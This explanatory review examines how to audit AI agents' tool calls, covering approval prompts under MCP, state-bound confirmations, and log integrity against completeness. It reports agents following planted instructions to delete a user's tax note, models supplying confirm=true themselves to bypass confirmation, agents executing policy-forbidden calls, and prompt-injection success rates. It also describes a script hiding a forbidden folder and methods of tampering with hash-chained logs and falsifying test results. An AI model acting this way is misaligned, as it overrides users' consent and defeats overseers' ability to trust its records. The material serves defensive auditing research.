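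In one case, an agent changed file permissions. The screenshots did not show which files this affected, but SCOUT inspected the disk and found that hidden password databases had become readable to every user. A before-and-after list of the intended folder would not have included them.

Chen and colleagues compared SCOUT with other checkers on two collections of computer tasks. The first column below gives the F1 score for unsafe runs, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of unsafe runs found. The second gives the share of safety judgments that were correct.

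| Checker | Access to the machine afterwards | F1 on AutoElicit-Bench | Accuracy on OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | No, last screenshot only | 11.1 | 26.4% |
| ZeroGUI | No, all screenshots | 69.1 | 70.0% |
| IRA | Yes | 38.9 | 43.6% |
| VAGEN | Yes | 29.4 | 39.2% |
| SCOUT | Yes | 75.4 | 76.4% |

All five used the same underlying model. IRA and VAGEN could inspect the machine and still did much worse than ZeroGUI, which could not. When Chen and colleagues had SCOUT write its checklist and investigate in a single step, its F1 score fell from 75.4 to 53.1. Access to the machine seems to help only if the checker has first worked out what could have gone wrong.

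SCOUT's lead over ZeroGUI is less certain than the table suggests. The checkers with machine access needed a live machine, so each judged a fresh set of runs, and the comparison partly reflects differences between those runs. SCOUT was also weaker at detecting sabotage, because it tended to rely on outcomes and gave too little weight to what the agent was trying to do.

A checker can look in the right folder and still be misled if it looks too late. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a script, `audit.py`, that secretly creates a forbidden folder. A later cleanup step removes the folder, so the final state looks clean, and the log shows only that the script ran.

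RAS-Eval checks the state throughout the run, but only the parts that a rule mentions. A rule might state that the folder `/tmp/harness/` must never exist. After each tool event, a small read-only check records whether it does, and a program then tests the rule against the whole sequence of results. For call 41, one rule could require `reports/old` to be gone at the end of the run, and another could forbid any change to the rest of `/home/ana/reports`.

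These checks are ordinary code, so they always return the same verdict on the same run. Fu and colleagues compared them with language models as judges, including one that could use tools. They changed the material the judges read, for example by shortening it or adding a false summary. In 40.9% of cases, at least one of these changes altered the tool-using judge's security verdict. However, someone has to write the rules for the checks in advance. A model drafted 956 rules for normal tasks, and Fu and colleagues had to revise 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict.

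### Linking an effect to a call

None of these observations shows who approved the deletion or why the model proposed it. A shared call identifier solves part of this problem. The client runtime could start each tool in a separate process and register it with the recorder as belonging to call 41. The recorder would then attach that identifier to every file operation by the process and its descendants, which is more reliable than matching operations to calls by time. ADF-EA similarly gives each attempt its own identifier and links evidence to it. A dishonest runtime could still attach the wrong identifier or none at all, but a working recorder would still log the deletion, and an auditor could ask why it has no matching approval.

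Other programs can change the same files, too. Li and colleagues make this point with a door: seeing it open does not establish which command opened it. Supporters can reply that snapshots taken immediately before and after a call leave little time for interference, and that operating-system events can resolve much of what remains. Suppose a file-synchronisation program was active during the deletion and the laptop recorded this:

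| Source | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Snapshot before call 41 | 12 files |
| Events from call 41's process | 11 files removed, one attempt refused because the file was locked |
| Events from the synchronisation program | One file removed |
| Snapshot after call 41 | No files |

Based on the two snapshots alone, call 41 would appear to have made 12 deletions, but the events attribute 11 to it. The events alone could also be incomplete if the recorder dropped some, which the snapshots would help reveal. If the agent asks a file manager that is already running to delete the folder, the events will show the file manager as the process that deleted it, so the request to the file manager also needs the call identifier.

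### The owner's control and the owner's privacy

Because Ana controls her laptop, she can interfere with a recorder just as she can with a gate. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they monitor as "tamper-proof", but AgentSight's main component is an ordinary background program that an administrator can stop. Ana could also edit a snapshot, or delete the files by hand and blame the agent.

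This objection is weaker for a company laptop, where the employer may control the recorder and the employee may have no administrator rights. On Ana's own laptop, the recorder could send each event to an outside witness immediately, so switching it off would leave a visible gap. An auditor could also compare the log with effects that were never reported to the witness. Neither measure guarantees that the laptop's reports are true, because an owner with full control can feed the recorder false events. The cloud provider's copy or last night's backup would be better evidence in her dispute with the company, because she could not alter them by changing the laptop's disk.

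The recorder can also collect far more information about Ana than the audit requires. AgentSight reads decrypted messages, and SCOUT can search files, open programs and look through screenshots. SCOUT's investigator is an agent with a shell, so it could change the evidence it inspects. Chen and colleagues ran it in isolated virtual machines, which limits the damage, but a check on Ana's laptop would need read-only access.

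Collecting less data addresses much of the privacy objection. AgentSight already discards events from programs outside the agent's process tree, and RAS-Eval's checks read only the state that a rule mentions. For call 41, the recorder could run from dispatch to result and save two listings of one folder, with hashes instead of file contents. This doesn't settle how long to keep the listings or what monitoring law allows. But this narrow record would not have revealed the exposed password databases that SCOUT found. To detect such side effects, the recorder would have to track everything the call's process changes, including files that Ana may not want an auditor to know about.

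## Does the approval cover the call that actually ran?

An auditor who finds "approved by ana" next to a completed deletion still has to establish that Ana approved that particular deletion. Of the record keepers in the four views, usually only the client runtime and the gate receive her answer. Many current products run tool calls without requesting the user's approval.

### Who asks the user

*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means strongly recommended but not required. The specification also recommends confirmation prompts and showing the tool's inputs before a call, but it lets developers choose the form of the interaction.

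Two programs can ask the user to approve a call. The host, which is the AI application, can display a prompt before it forwards the call. The tool server can also send the user a question through a feature called elicitation, but only if the host relays it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code on both sides to find out how often either one requests approval by default.

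The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program flagged likely candidates, and two language models from different companies classified 366 of them by reading the code. A third model settled disagreements, leaving 269 destructive tools. The program had overlooked most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 repositories from the sample and used that list to correct their estimates.

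They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but runs anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
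| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

Tools in the third row reject a deletion until the call includes something like `confirm=true`. But the model writes the arguments, so it can add the flag without asking anyone. In one set of tests, a model did this on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation. Finding `confirm=true` in a server's log is therefore not evidence that a person confirmed the deletion.

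The hosts rarely make up for this. Yao and colleagues traced the default path of a tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs). Only seven prompt the user before ordinary MCP calls, and another 32 have no approval step (16 applications and all 16 SDKs). The researchers also paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application, and 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. Across all 41 hosts, the figure is 74.9%.

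These percentages are shares of software combinations, not of calls by real users, who may have changed the settings. They also depend heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, whose behaviour the researchers took from documentation, lowers the 60.7% to 47.5%.

Some server developers leave confirmation to the client. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because its developers expect MCP clients to ask the user. If a user connects it to Cline or LibreChat, which by default neither prompt the user nor relay a server's questions, its tool calls run without confirmation.

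The missing prompt matters because models can act on planted instructions. Yao and colleagues asked agents built on four SDKs to list some notes and delete one. The list contained an instruction to also delete a note about tax records. Four of the five low-cost models they tested deleted the tax note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did.

### What would close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results for the 25 applications would change under different defaults. In the last column, "harmless" tools are those that their program flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged not destructive.

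| Default | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a human answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

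Relaying questions would achieve little because most destructive tools never send one. Prompting for every tool without a "safe" label would work much better, but people would also have to answer far more prompts about harmless tools. The last column doesn't include the extra prompts for unlabeled read-only tools because it covers only tools that look destructive.

The 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose own labels mark them as safe. Including the tools that the program missed would raise the figure to at least 10.6% across all hosts. A dishonest server could also mislabel its tools to avoid the prompt, but Yao and colleagues exclude this case. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

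### An approval the server cannot see

The last row of the table shows a different problem. A server that requires a human answer would refuse many calls that the user had already approved when the host prompted them, because the server cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues put this at 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

Only the host therefore has evidence of the approval. When the local file server receives the call to delete `reports/old`, the request looks the same whether Ana clicked "yes", an old rule allowed it or nobody asked, so the server can log the deletion but not the approval. The mail provider in the third view can't log the approval either.

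Elicitation only partly solves this. The host returns the user's answer in a field that contains, for example, "accept". A host that works as intended returns what Ana chose, but a program could fill in the same word, and the server would receive the same response.

Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval, so that servers refuse calls only when no person was asked. This would remove most unnecessary refusals. But a declaration about a host's general practice is poor evidence that a person approved a particular call. For an audit, the client runtime would have to send each call with an approval of that specific call, signed with a key the server can check.

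### Tying an approval to one call

An approval sent with a call needs to match that call and no other, or someone could attach it to a different call. Five facts largely establish that match.

The argument digest ensures that nobody changes the path after Ana's click. It should cover the full path, because `reports/old` can refer to different folders. The tool's version matters because an update can change what the same arguments do. SchemaCaps covers part of this by tying approvals to the schema. The approver's identity shows whether the approval came from Ana, a colleague or a rule. An expiry time and a single-use marker prevent the late and repeated deletions described in the first view.

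Even when all five match, the call can have an effect the approval didn't cover. Suppose Ana approves call 41, but the client runtime is busy and starts the deletion 25 seconds later. In the meantime, her word processor saves a new report in the folder.

| Fact | At approval, 14:02:15 | At dispatch, 14:02:40 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | `/home/ana/reports/old` | `/home/ana/reports/old` | Yes |
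| Tool version | 2.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Approver | Ana | Ana | Yes |
| Expiry | 14:12:15 | Still valid | Yes |
| Earlier uses | None | None | Yes |
| Folder contents | 12 files | 13 files | No |

Without the last row, the runtime would delete a report that did not exist when Ana approved the call. Comparing argument digests cannot detect this because the arguments are identical. They name a location on the disk, and the effect of the call depends on what is there when it runs.

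A file count would catch this case but not a replacement, in which the folder still holds 12 files and one of them is new. A digest of the state is safer:

*s* = *H*((name₁, *h*₁), …, (nameₙ, *h*ₙ))

Here *H* is a hash function, and each *h* is the hash of one file's contents, with the files in a fixed order. The runtime computes *s* when it displays the prompt and again just before the deletion. If the two values differ, the runtime can ask Ana again or delete only the 12 files on the approved list. The second option avoids another prompt but leaves the folder and the new report in place.

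Someone has to decide how much state the digest covers. If it covers all of `/home/ana`, the browser could invalidate Ana's approval by saving a temporary file. If it covers only the folder, it misses other facts that may have influenced her. For example, she might have approved the call because last night's backup contained all 12 reports, and a program may have deleted that backup since.

A short gap also remains between the second check and the deletion. On the laptop, the runtime can narrow this gap by moving the folder to a private location, then checking and deleting it there. Programs that look for the folder at its old path will no longer find it, but a program that already has a file open may still write to that file.

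### How LeanGuard includes the state

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ties confirmations to the state. The gate is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. A call that needs confirmation goes through five steps.

1. The host takes a snapshot of the relevant data and computes a revision, which is a digest of the state that the permission depends on.
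2. It builds a confirmation request from the action, the arguments, the resource, the revision and the details that the user will see.
3. LeanGuard accepts the user's answer only if it matches all of these and nobody has revoked or used it.
4. Before the tool runs, LeanGuard records a dispatch reservation. This uses up the confirmation immediately, without waiting for the tool to report success.
5. Afterwards, it records success, failure or an unknown outcome. An unknown outcome keeps its reservation, so the system does not retry the call automatically.

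If the revision covered the contents of `reports/old`, the thirteenth file would change the revision. Ana's confirmation would no longer match, and LeanGuard would block the deletion until she confirmed again. The reservation serves the same purpose as the "started" record in the first view.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, the call meets every applicable requirement and every check runs without an error. It therefore rejects the call if the host can't read the folder. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program follows this logic for any policy written in its language. They assume that the snapshot is accurate and that every consequential call goes through the gate, both of which are hard to guarantee on Ana's laptop.

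LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. The first, τ²-bench, has 278 customer-service tasks. In 1,390 runs without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With LeanGuard they executed none, as expected of a gate that runs only the calls its policy allows. It also stopped 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation. The agents completed 70.9% of the tasks when LeanGuard explained its refusals and 68.9% when it didn't. Without a gate they completed 72.7%, and the difference between this and the 70.9% could be due to chance.

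The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, 12.5% compared with 53.1%, largely because the test setup didn't give them permission to write anything. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require writing, the completion rate hardly changed.

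These results are good evidence that LeanGuard enforces its rules, but weak evidence about binding approvals to state. No DTap session contained a confirmation, so that benchmark never tested a valid one. On τ²-bench, a language model simulated the confirmation screen. Sankar and colleagues did not compare LeanGuard with a version that ignores state revisions, so the benefit of checking them remains unmeasured.

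The confirmations were sometimes wrong. A judge model flagged 182 executed calls in the guarded τ²-bench runs as breaking the benchmark's policy. LeanGuard had a matching confirmation for 71 of them, but the judge model's assessment of consent, based on the conversation, differed. The judge model also made mistakes, but an audit found that the simulated screen had generated some confirmations incorrectly, including one that dropped the customer's payment limit. The proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

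*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar combination. Its gate checks the call against a trusted snapshot of the target system and uses up a one-time permission before running it.

### A draft that leaves the state out

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes a detailed design that still omits the state. Every tool call remains a candidate until a protected component has checked it and issued a permission for that call alone. A second component compares the permission with the actual call, marks the permission as used and runs the tool. In one of Das's examples, a permission to refund 12.00 cannot authorise a refund of 1,200.00.

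This is an individual's informational Internet-Draft that expires on 28 February 2027. Das, an independent inventor, reports no tests and says patent applications are pending on some of the concepts.

The permission covers the argument digest, the tool and function, the destination, the component that may run the call, and the current versions of the policy and the revocation state. It also expires and works only once. A call's description can include the source of the instruction, such as the user or a retrieved document. This would help against prompt injection if the client runtime can identify the source correctly.

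None of these fields describes the contents of the folder, so the call with 13 files would pass every check. Das's sample permission lasts only nine seconds, but that time starts when the protected component issues the permission. Ana may have clicked well before then, because Das treats human approval as an input to the first check.

Two technical choices also weaken the draft as a basis for evidence. The draft lets each implementation choose how to format the arguments before hashing, so two components could compute different digests for the same call. It also treats using up the permission and running the tool as one atomic step, where both happen or neither does. A local program can't guarantee this if the power fails just after an email leaves the laptop. LeanGuard's reservation handles that case better because it allows for an unknown outcome.

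### What a click shows about the person

Even with every field bound, an approval shows only that someone or something answered a prompt about this call. To judge whether Ana made an informed decision, an auditor would first need to know what the prompt displayed. "Delete reports/old?" and "Delete 12 files, 3 of them changed this week?" lead to the same call, but only the second shows her what she will lose. The prompt's text should come from software outside the model, since a model influenced by a planted instruction could describe the deletion as "clear temporary files".

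*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) treats both this display and the binding of effects as security problems. Yao and colleagues report attacking the approval paths of three designs, including MCP's elicitation.

How long a prompt was open is useful mainly as evidence against a careful review. Ana could not have read 12 file names in a third of a second, but we can't tell from the eight seconds she took on call 41 whether she read them or was doing something else.

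People approve nearly everything when prompts are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to object more often when a prompt describes a larger piece of work.

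In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses by default in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

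Anthropic published these results to support its own product decision. The testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own machines, and Anthropic doesn't report the classifier's false alarm rate in this experiment. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a person who clicked "yes" after 50 earlier prompts had examined the command. An auditor would also benefit from knowing how many prompts Ana had already answered that day.

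### Asking each time or deciding in advance

Many approvals come from rules that a user set earlier. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

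If Ana allowed all Python commands in January, a script could delete `reports/old` in October under that rule. The log line "approved by ana" would be misleading, because she approved a type of command months before the call existed. The record should identify the rule, its version and when she accepted it. If a classifier made the decision, the auditor also needs the classifier's version and its input, because a later version might decide differently.

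Metere makes the best case for deciding in advance. People who must approve every irreversible call will start approving without reading, so Metere would have an expert examine each skill once, and a person would then be prompted only for what the examination didn't cover. Each skill starts as "unverified", and at that level a person must decide on every irreversible call it makes. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has reviewed the skill and vouches for a list of permitted actions. The "tested" level adds a run against deliberate attacks, and the "formal" level requires a machine-checkable proof, which Metere describes as aspirational. The agent cannot raise a skill's level during a session.

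Fixed rules also make decisions easier to check than a person's clicks, because two operators with the same requests and the same policy file reach the same decisions, and an auditor can repeat them. But at the "declared" level, the arrangement depends on one reviewer's judgment. Metere also presents no measurements of how many prompts the arrangement would save or how many harmful calls it would let through.

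A well-written rule can handle the thirteenth file without a second prompt. Suppose Ana's rule lets the agent delete up to 20 files from `/home/ana/reports`, as long as each is more than a year old. If the runtime checks the folder's contents against the rule at dispatch, the 12 old reports meet the condition and the new one doesn't. The rule describes acceptable effects instead of approving one proposed call, so it doesn't rely on an earlier snapshot that could become outdated. A rule that limits only the path would let the agent delete all 13 files.

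The case for asking each time is that Ana may know something that no rule contains. All 12 reports could be more than a year old and still be the ones she needs for a tax inspection next week. An approval of this particular deletion would also be better evidence in her dispute with the company than a general rule from January. The low rejection rates count against constant prompting, but the 39% figure for plans suggests that people can still use judgment when the question is worth considering. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

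The two approaches work best together, with rules for narrow or reversible actions and a prompt that lists the actual effects for the rest. Their remaining weakness is that each approval covers only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how an action that is acceptable by itself can complete something the user has forbidden. For instance, Ana might prohibit the agent from publishing her reports. It could copy them into a folder called `shared`, which she allows, and later make that folder public, which she also allows because she remembers it as empty.

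The digest of each call would be correct, and so would the state of the folder at each approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from and shows the user the combined consequence of the pending action. Using its monitor as a gate sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that took place. On Ana's laptop, the ledger would have to track the reports from one folder to the other, including copies made by a script, for the second prompt to warn her that the folder now contained them.

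## Can a log show that nothing is missing?

Even if Ana's approval matches call 41 in every field, the agent may have made other calls that left no record. An auditor therefore has to distinguish a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered a record since the program wrote it, from its completeness, which means that every call that took effect has a record. Hash chains and signatures protect integrity, but there is dispute over whether they can also support a claim of completeness.

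### A chain that verifies after a deletion

Suppose the client runtime logs six calls in a hash chain. Whoever keeps the log wants to hide the fourth call, a deletion, so they remove its record and recompute the hashes after it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List `reports` | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Read `budget.csv` | 90c7 | 90c7 |
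| 3. Rename `notes.txt` | b26e | b26e |
| 4. Delete `reports/old` | 17d4 | (removed) |
| 5. Copy `budget.csv` | e803 | 5ac9 |
| 6. Email a summary | 4b5f | d172 |

A program that checks the edited log recomputes five hashes, and all five match. Signatures don't help if the keeper also has the signing key. If the records are numbered, the keeper can renumber them.

When halo-record, an open-source recorder for AI agents, launched, its developer, brian_kuan, wrote in *Show HN* that a hash chain kept by the vendor proves that nobody edited the log, but not that nobody left something out. Commenters rightly objected that the vendor could also edit records and recompute the hashes, so the chain doesn't protect against either edits or omissions by the vendor.

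A log's numbering is harder to falsify when someone other than the log's keeper assigns the numbers. If the agent service numbers each call it sends and call 4 is missing from the laptop's log, the numbers jump from 3 to 5, and the keeper can't renumber the service's copy to match. *HANSARD* (2026) applies this idea by having independent recorders number everything that passes through channels such as tool calls and messages between agents, so an omission on one of these channels leaves a visible gap. A deletion performed by a script gets no number unless a recorder covers that channel too.

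### What a witness catches

A witness, meaning a party outside the keeper's control, can store the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose it stores "6" and "4b5f" at 15:00, after all six calls. An auditor can later recompute the hash of the log's first six records and compare it with "4b5f".

| What the keeper does after 15:00 | What the witness's next visit shows |
|---|---|
| Removes record 4 and recomputes the rest | Only five records remain, so the keeper is caught |
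| Removes record 4 and adds a harmless record to restore the count | The count is right, but the hash after six records is wrong |
| Runs a seventh call at 15:30 and removes its record at 15:40 | Nothing, because the witness never saw the record |
| Runs a call without ever recording it | Nothing |
| Sends no count or hash at the next visit | A missed visit, but not the reason for it |

The witness can show that someone changed the log, but it can't restore record 4 from a hash. More frequent visits shorten the period in which a keeper can remove new records. The client runtime could also send the witness the hash of each "started" record before running the tool, but the agent would then need a connection for every call.

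### Logs on machines that someone takes over

Older research asked how a machine could protect its existing records from an intruder who takes control of it later. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. In a simple version, the machine authenticates record *n* with a secret key *K*ₙ, replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ₙ)

An auditor keeps *K*₁ on another machine and can compute every later key from it. If malware takes over the laptop after record 4, it finds only *K*₅. It can't reverse the hash to get *K*₄, so it can't forge a replacement for record 4.

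Schneier and Kelsey's method for untrusted machines also changes its keys in this way. A trusted machine holds the starting key, and the logging machine encrypts its records and links them in a hash chain. A log that ends normally has a closing record, so if an intruder cuts the log short, it looks unfinished, as it would after a crash.

Both methods assume that the machine could be trusted when the log began. Ana, or the company that wrote the client, could have saved *K*₁ on the first day and used it later to rewrite the whole log. The methods would therefore protect the log against malware that arrives in June, but they wouldn't settle Ana's dispute with the company.

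Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach dealt with an untrusted log keeper by arranging the records in a Merkle tree, the same structure of hashes that PunkGo uses. The hash at the top, called the root, depends on every record. Certificate Transparency, a public system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses a similar tree. Its consistency proofs show that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the witness had visited after the fourth record and stored the root *R*₄, where each *r* is the hash of one record:

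*R*₄ = *H*(*H*(*r*₁, *r*₂), *H*(*r*₃, *r*₄))

*R*₆ = *H*(*R*₄, *H*(*r*₅, *r*₆))

When the log reaches six records, the keeper sends the new root *R*₆ and the value *H*(*r*₅, *r*₆). Without reading the records, the witness combines that value with its stored *R*₄ and checks that the result equals *R*₆. If the keeper has removed record 4, it can't feasibly find a value that makes the result match *R*₆.

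The keeper could still show Ana a log with the deletion and the company a log without it, and each log would pass every check on its own. Nobody will discover this unless Ana and the company compare the signed roots they received or use the same witness. If the roots differ for the same number of records, the keeper has shown them different logs. If the logs have different lengths, Ana and the company can demand a consistency proof, which the keeper can't produce.

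| Design | Records from before a takeover | Records from after it | Different logs for different readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Yee | The intruder can't forge them but can cut off the end of the log | No protection | Not covered |
| Schneier and Kelsey | The intruder also can't read them, and a cut leaves no closing record | No protection | Not covered |
| Crosby and Wallach; Certificate Transparency | Nobody can change them unnoticed once an outsider holds a root that covers them | They may be false, but the next saved root fixes their content | Readers can detect them by comparing roots |

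Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject a certificate unless there is evidence that public logs have accepted it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. The Kubernetes design in *Sovereign Execution Broker* similarly rejects changes that have no ledger entry. Most agent logs lack this safeguard, so a deletion on Ana's laptop works whether or not anyone logs it.

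### Two recent recorders

Halo-record implements the simple witness. According to Halo, the package sends the witness only a record count and the latest hash, so the records stay with the vendor. Halo's page has no timing or storage measurements. Halo calls the comparison with the witness a "completeness verdict", which is too generous because the witness can't detect when a vendor never writes a record, which Halo itself lists as one way to hide an action.

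Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund the project with a hosted witness service. One commenter at the launch suggested that vendors could publish each record to the customer immediately instead of using a separate witness. In Ana's case, the agent service could hold the hashes of her laptop's log. The service would then be able to detect if Ana edited the log, but she would want a witness of her own if she suspected the company's client software.

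*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain as the witness. Its recorder chains the events, groups them into trees of 100 and publishes a 32-byte root for each tree. The paper compares the recorder with plain logging on simulated workloads of 10,000 events.

| Cost per event | Plain JSON log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
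| 99th percentile | 30.7 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The occasional delay of 30 milliseconds comes from preparing the root for publication, which a production system could do in the background. Assuming fixed fees and currency prices, publishing roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the keeper would have up to 100 seconds to remove an event before the next root is published. Publishing a root for every ten events would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

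In the tampering tests, a hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log, missing only changes to the last event. It caught them because the later hashes no longer matched, but whoever keeps the log could have recomputed those hashes. Another test came closer to this threat by using a second, internally valid version of the log. The verifier detected all ten such versions when roots were published and none when they were not.

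Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, because their system protects only the events that reach the recorder. They suggest using attested hardware to run the component that passes calls to tools, which would make a bypass harder.

### Why a second source is necessary

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better protection of a log can't show that the log is complete. If an agent makes two calls with Ana's approval, then makes a third without it and leaves that call out of the log, the log is identical to one from an afternoon with only the two approved calls. A method that reads only the log must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases. If it confirms that Ana approved every call, it will be wrong when there was a third. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes don't change this, because they cover only the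 records that the log's keeper submits.

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that someone else writes and that no relevant action can bypass. Financial auditors do this when they start from a third party's confirmation and look for the matching entry in a company's books. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classifies that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

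Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If the log of approvals is complete, one email without an approval refutes the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent. Supporting that claim requires evidence that every email the agent sent was checked against the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in *Hearsay* (2026). They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger of the traffic between aider and the model revealed the falsification in every run.

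Even honest software, which supporters of the first view say many investigations involve, sometimes leaves things out of its logs. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, without modifications. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent's log lacked tool calls that the model had proposed. SWE-agent had rejected the replies containing those calls, for example because a reply contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls had no effects, so the logs could still be a complete record of the calls that did, but they would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the model had tried to do.

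Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to identify the altered logs. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. The human readers' majority verdict was right for only 37% of the altered logs. In a later set of runs, a mechanical comparison with the ledger, using rules fixed beforehand, found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

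The agent service holds one side of such a ledger, since it sends every proposal and receives every result. It could compare its conversation with the laptop's log to find proposals that the laptop left out, or logged calls that the service never sent. The comparison would miss a false result, because the laptop could write the same falsehood in its log and in the result it sends to the service. Dai and colleagues created a similar case by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. Their record of the model's traffic also contained the false results. A separate record of how each process ended revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

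That arrangement depended on a sandbox whose operator kept the ledger out of the agent's reach. As an outside check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly. On Ana's laptop, the agent service could provide similar copies of the messages, but she would still control the record of local processes.

### Matching records with effects

Metere turns reconciliation into a test that a run either passes or fails. The auditor chooses a set of objects that the agent can change, such as the files in `/home/ana`, and compares their state before and after the run. This gives a list of observed changes, *D*. A second list, *S*, contains every record of a successfully executed irreversible call. The run passes if

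π(*D*) = π(*S*)

where π keeps only the operation and target of each entry. Repeated entries count separately, so each change needs its own record and each record its own change. In the folder example, with one record for each deleted file, the test gives these results:

| Deletions in the log | Observed changes | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Those 12 files are gone | Pass | The log matches the disk |
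| None | 12 files are gone | Fail, with changes but no records | A script bypassed the gate |
| 12 | All 12 files remain | Fail, with records but no changes | Someone forged the records, or the tool failed silently |
| 12 in `reports/old` | 12 files are gone from another folder | Fail in both directions | The path led to the wrong folder |
| 12 | 11 files are gone | Fail, with one unmatched record | One file was locked |

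Both lists must use the same units. If the log has one record for the folder but the other list has 12 files, even a correct deletion will fail the comparison.

The test also needs a list of changes stored where the client runtime can't write to it. Metere describes *D* as the runtime's own statement of what happened, so a compromised runtime could make the two lists match. Independent snapshots or a system recorder could supply the changes on disk. Sending an email changes nothing in Ana's folder, so the auditor would need the mail provider's log or a receipt like Sello's. The comparison misses anything outside the chosen set of objects.

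Metere acknowledges that the test misses several other failures. The agent may write the wrong content to the right file, or read data and secretly send it elsewhere. Another program may change a file between the first snapshot and the agent's first action, and an attacker may act on the same target as an approved call.

Because the test measures only the net change, it misses a file that the agent creates and then deletes without recording either step. If the agent records both steps properly, the test raises a false alarm. The definition of *S* also doesn't require each executed call to have an approval. A runtime that skipped Ana's prompt but logged the deletion would pass, so the auditor should also look for a decision with the same request identifier as the deletion.

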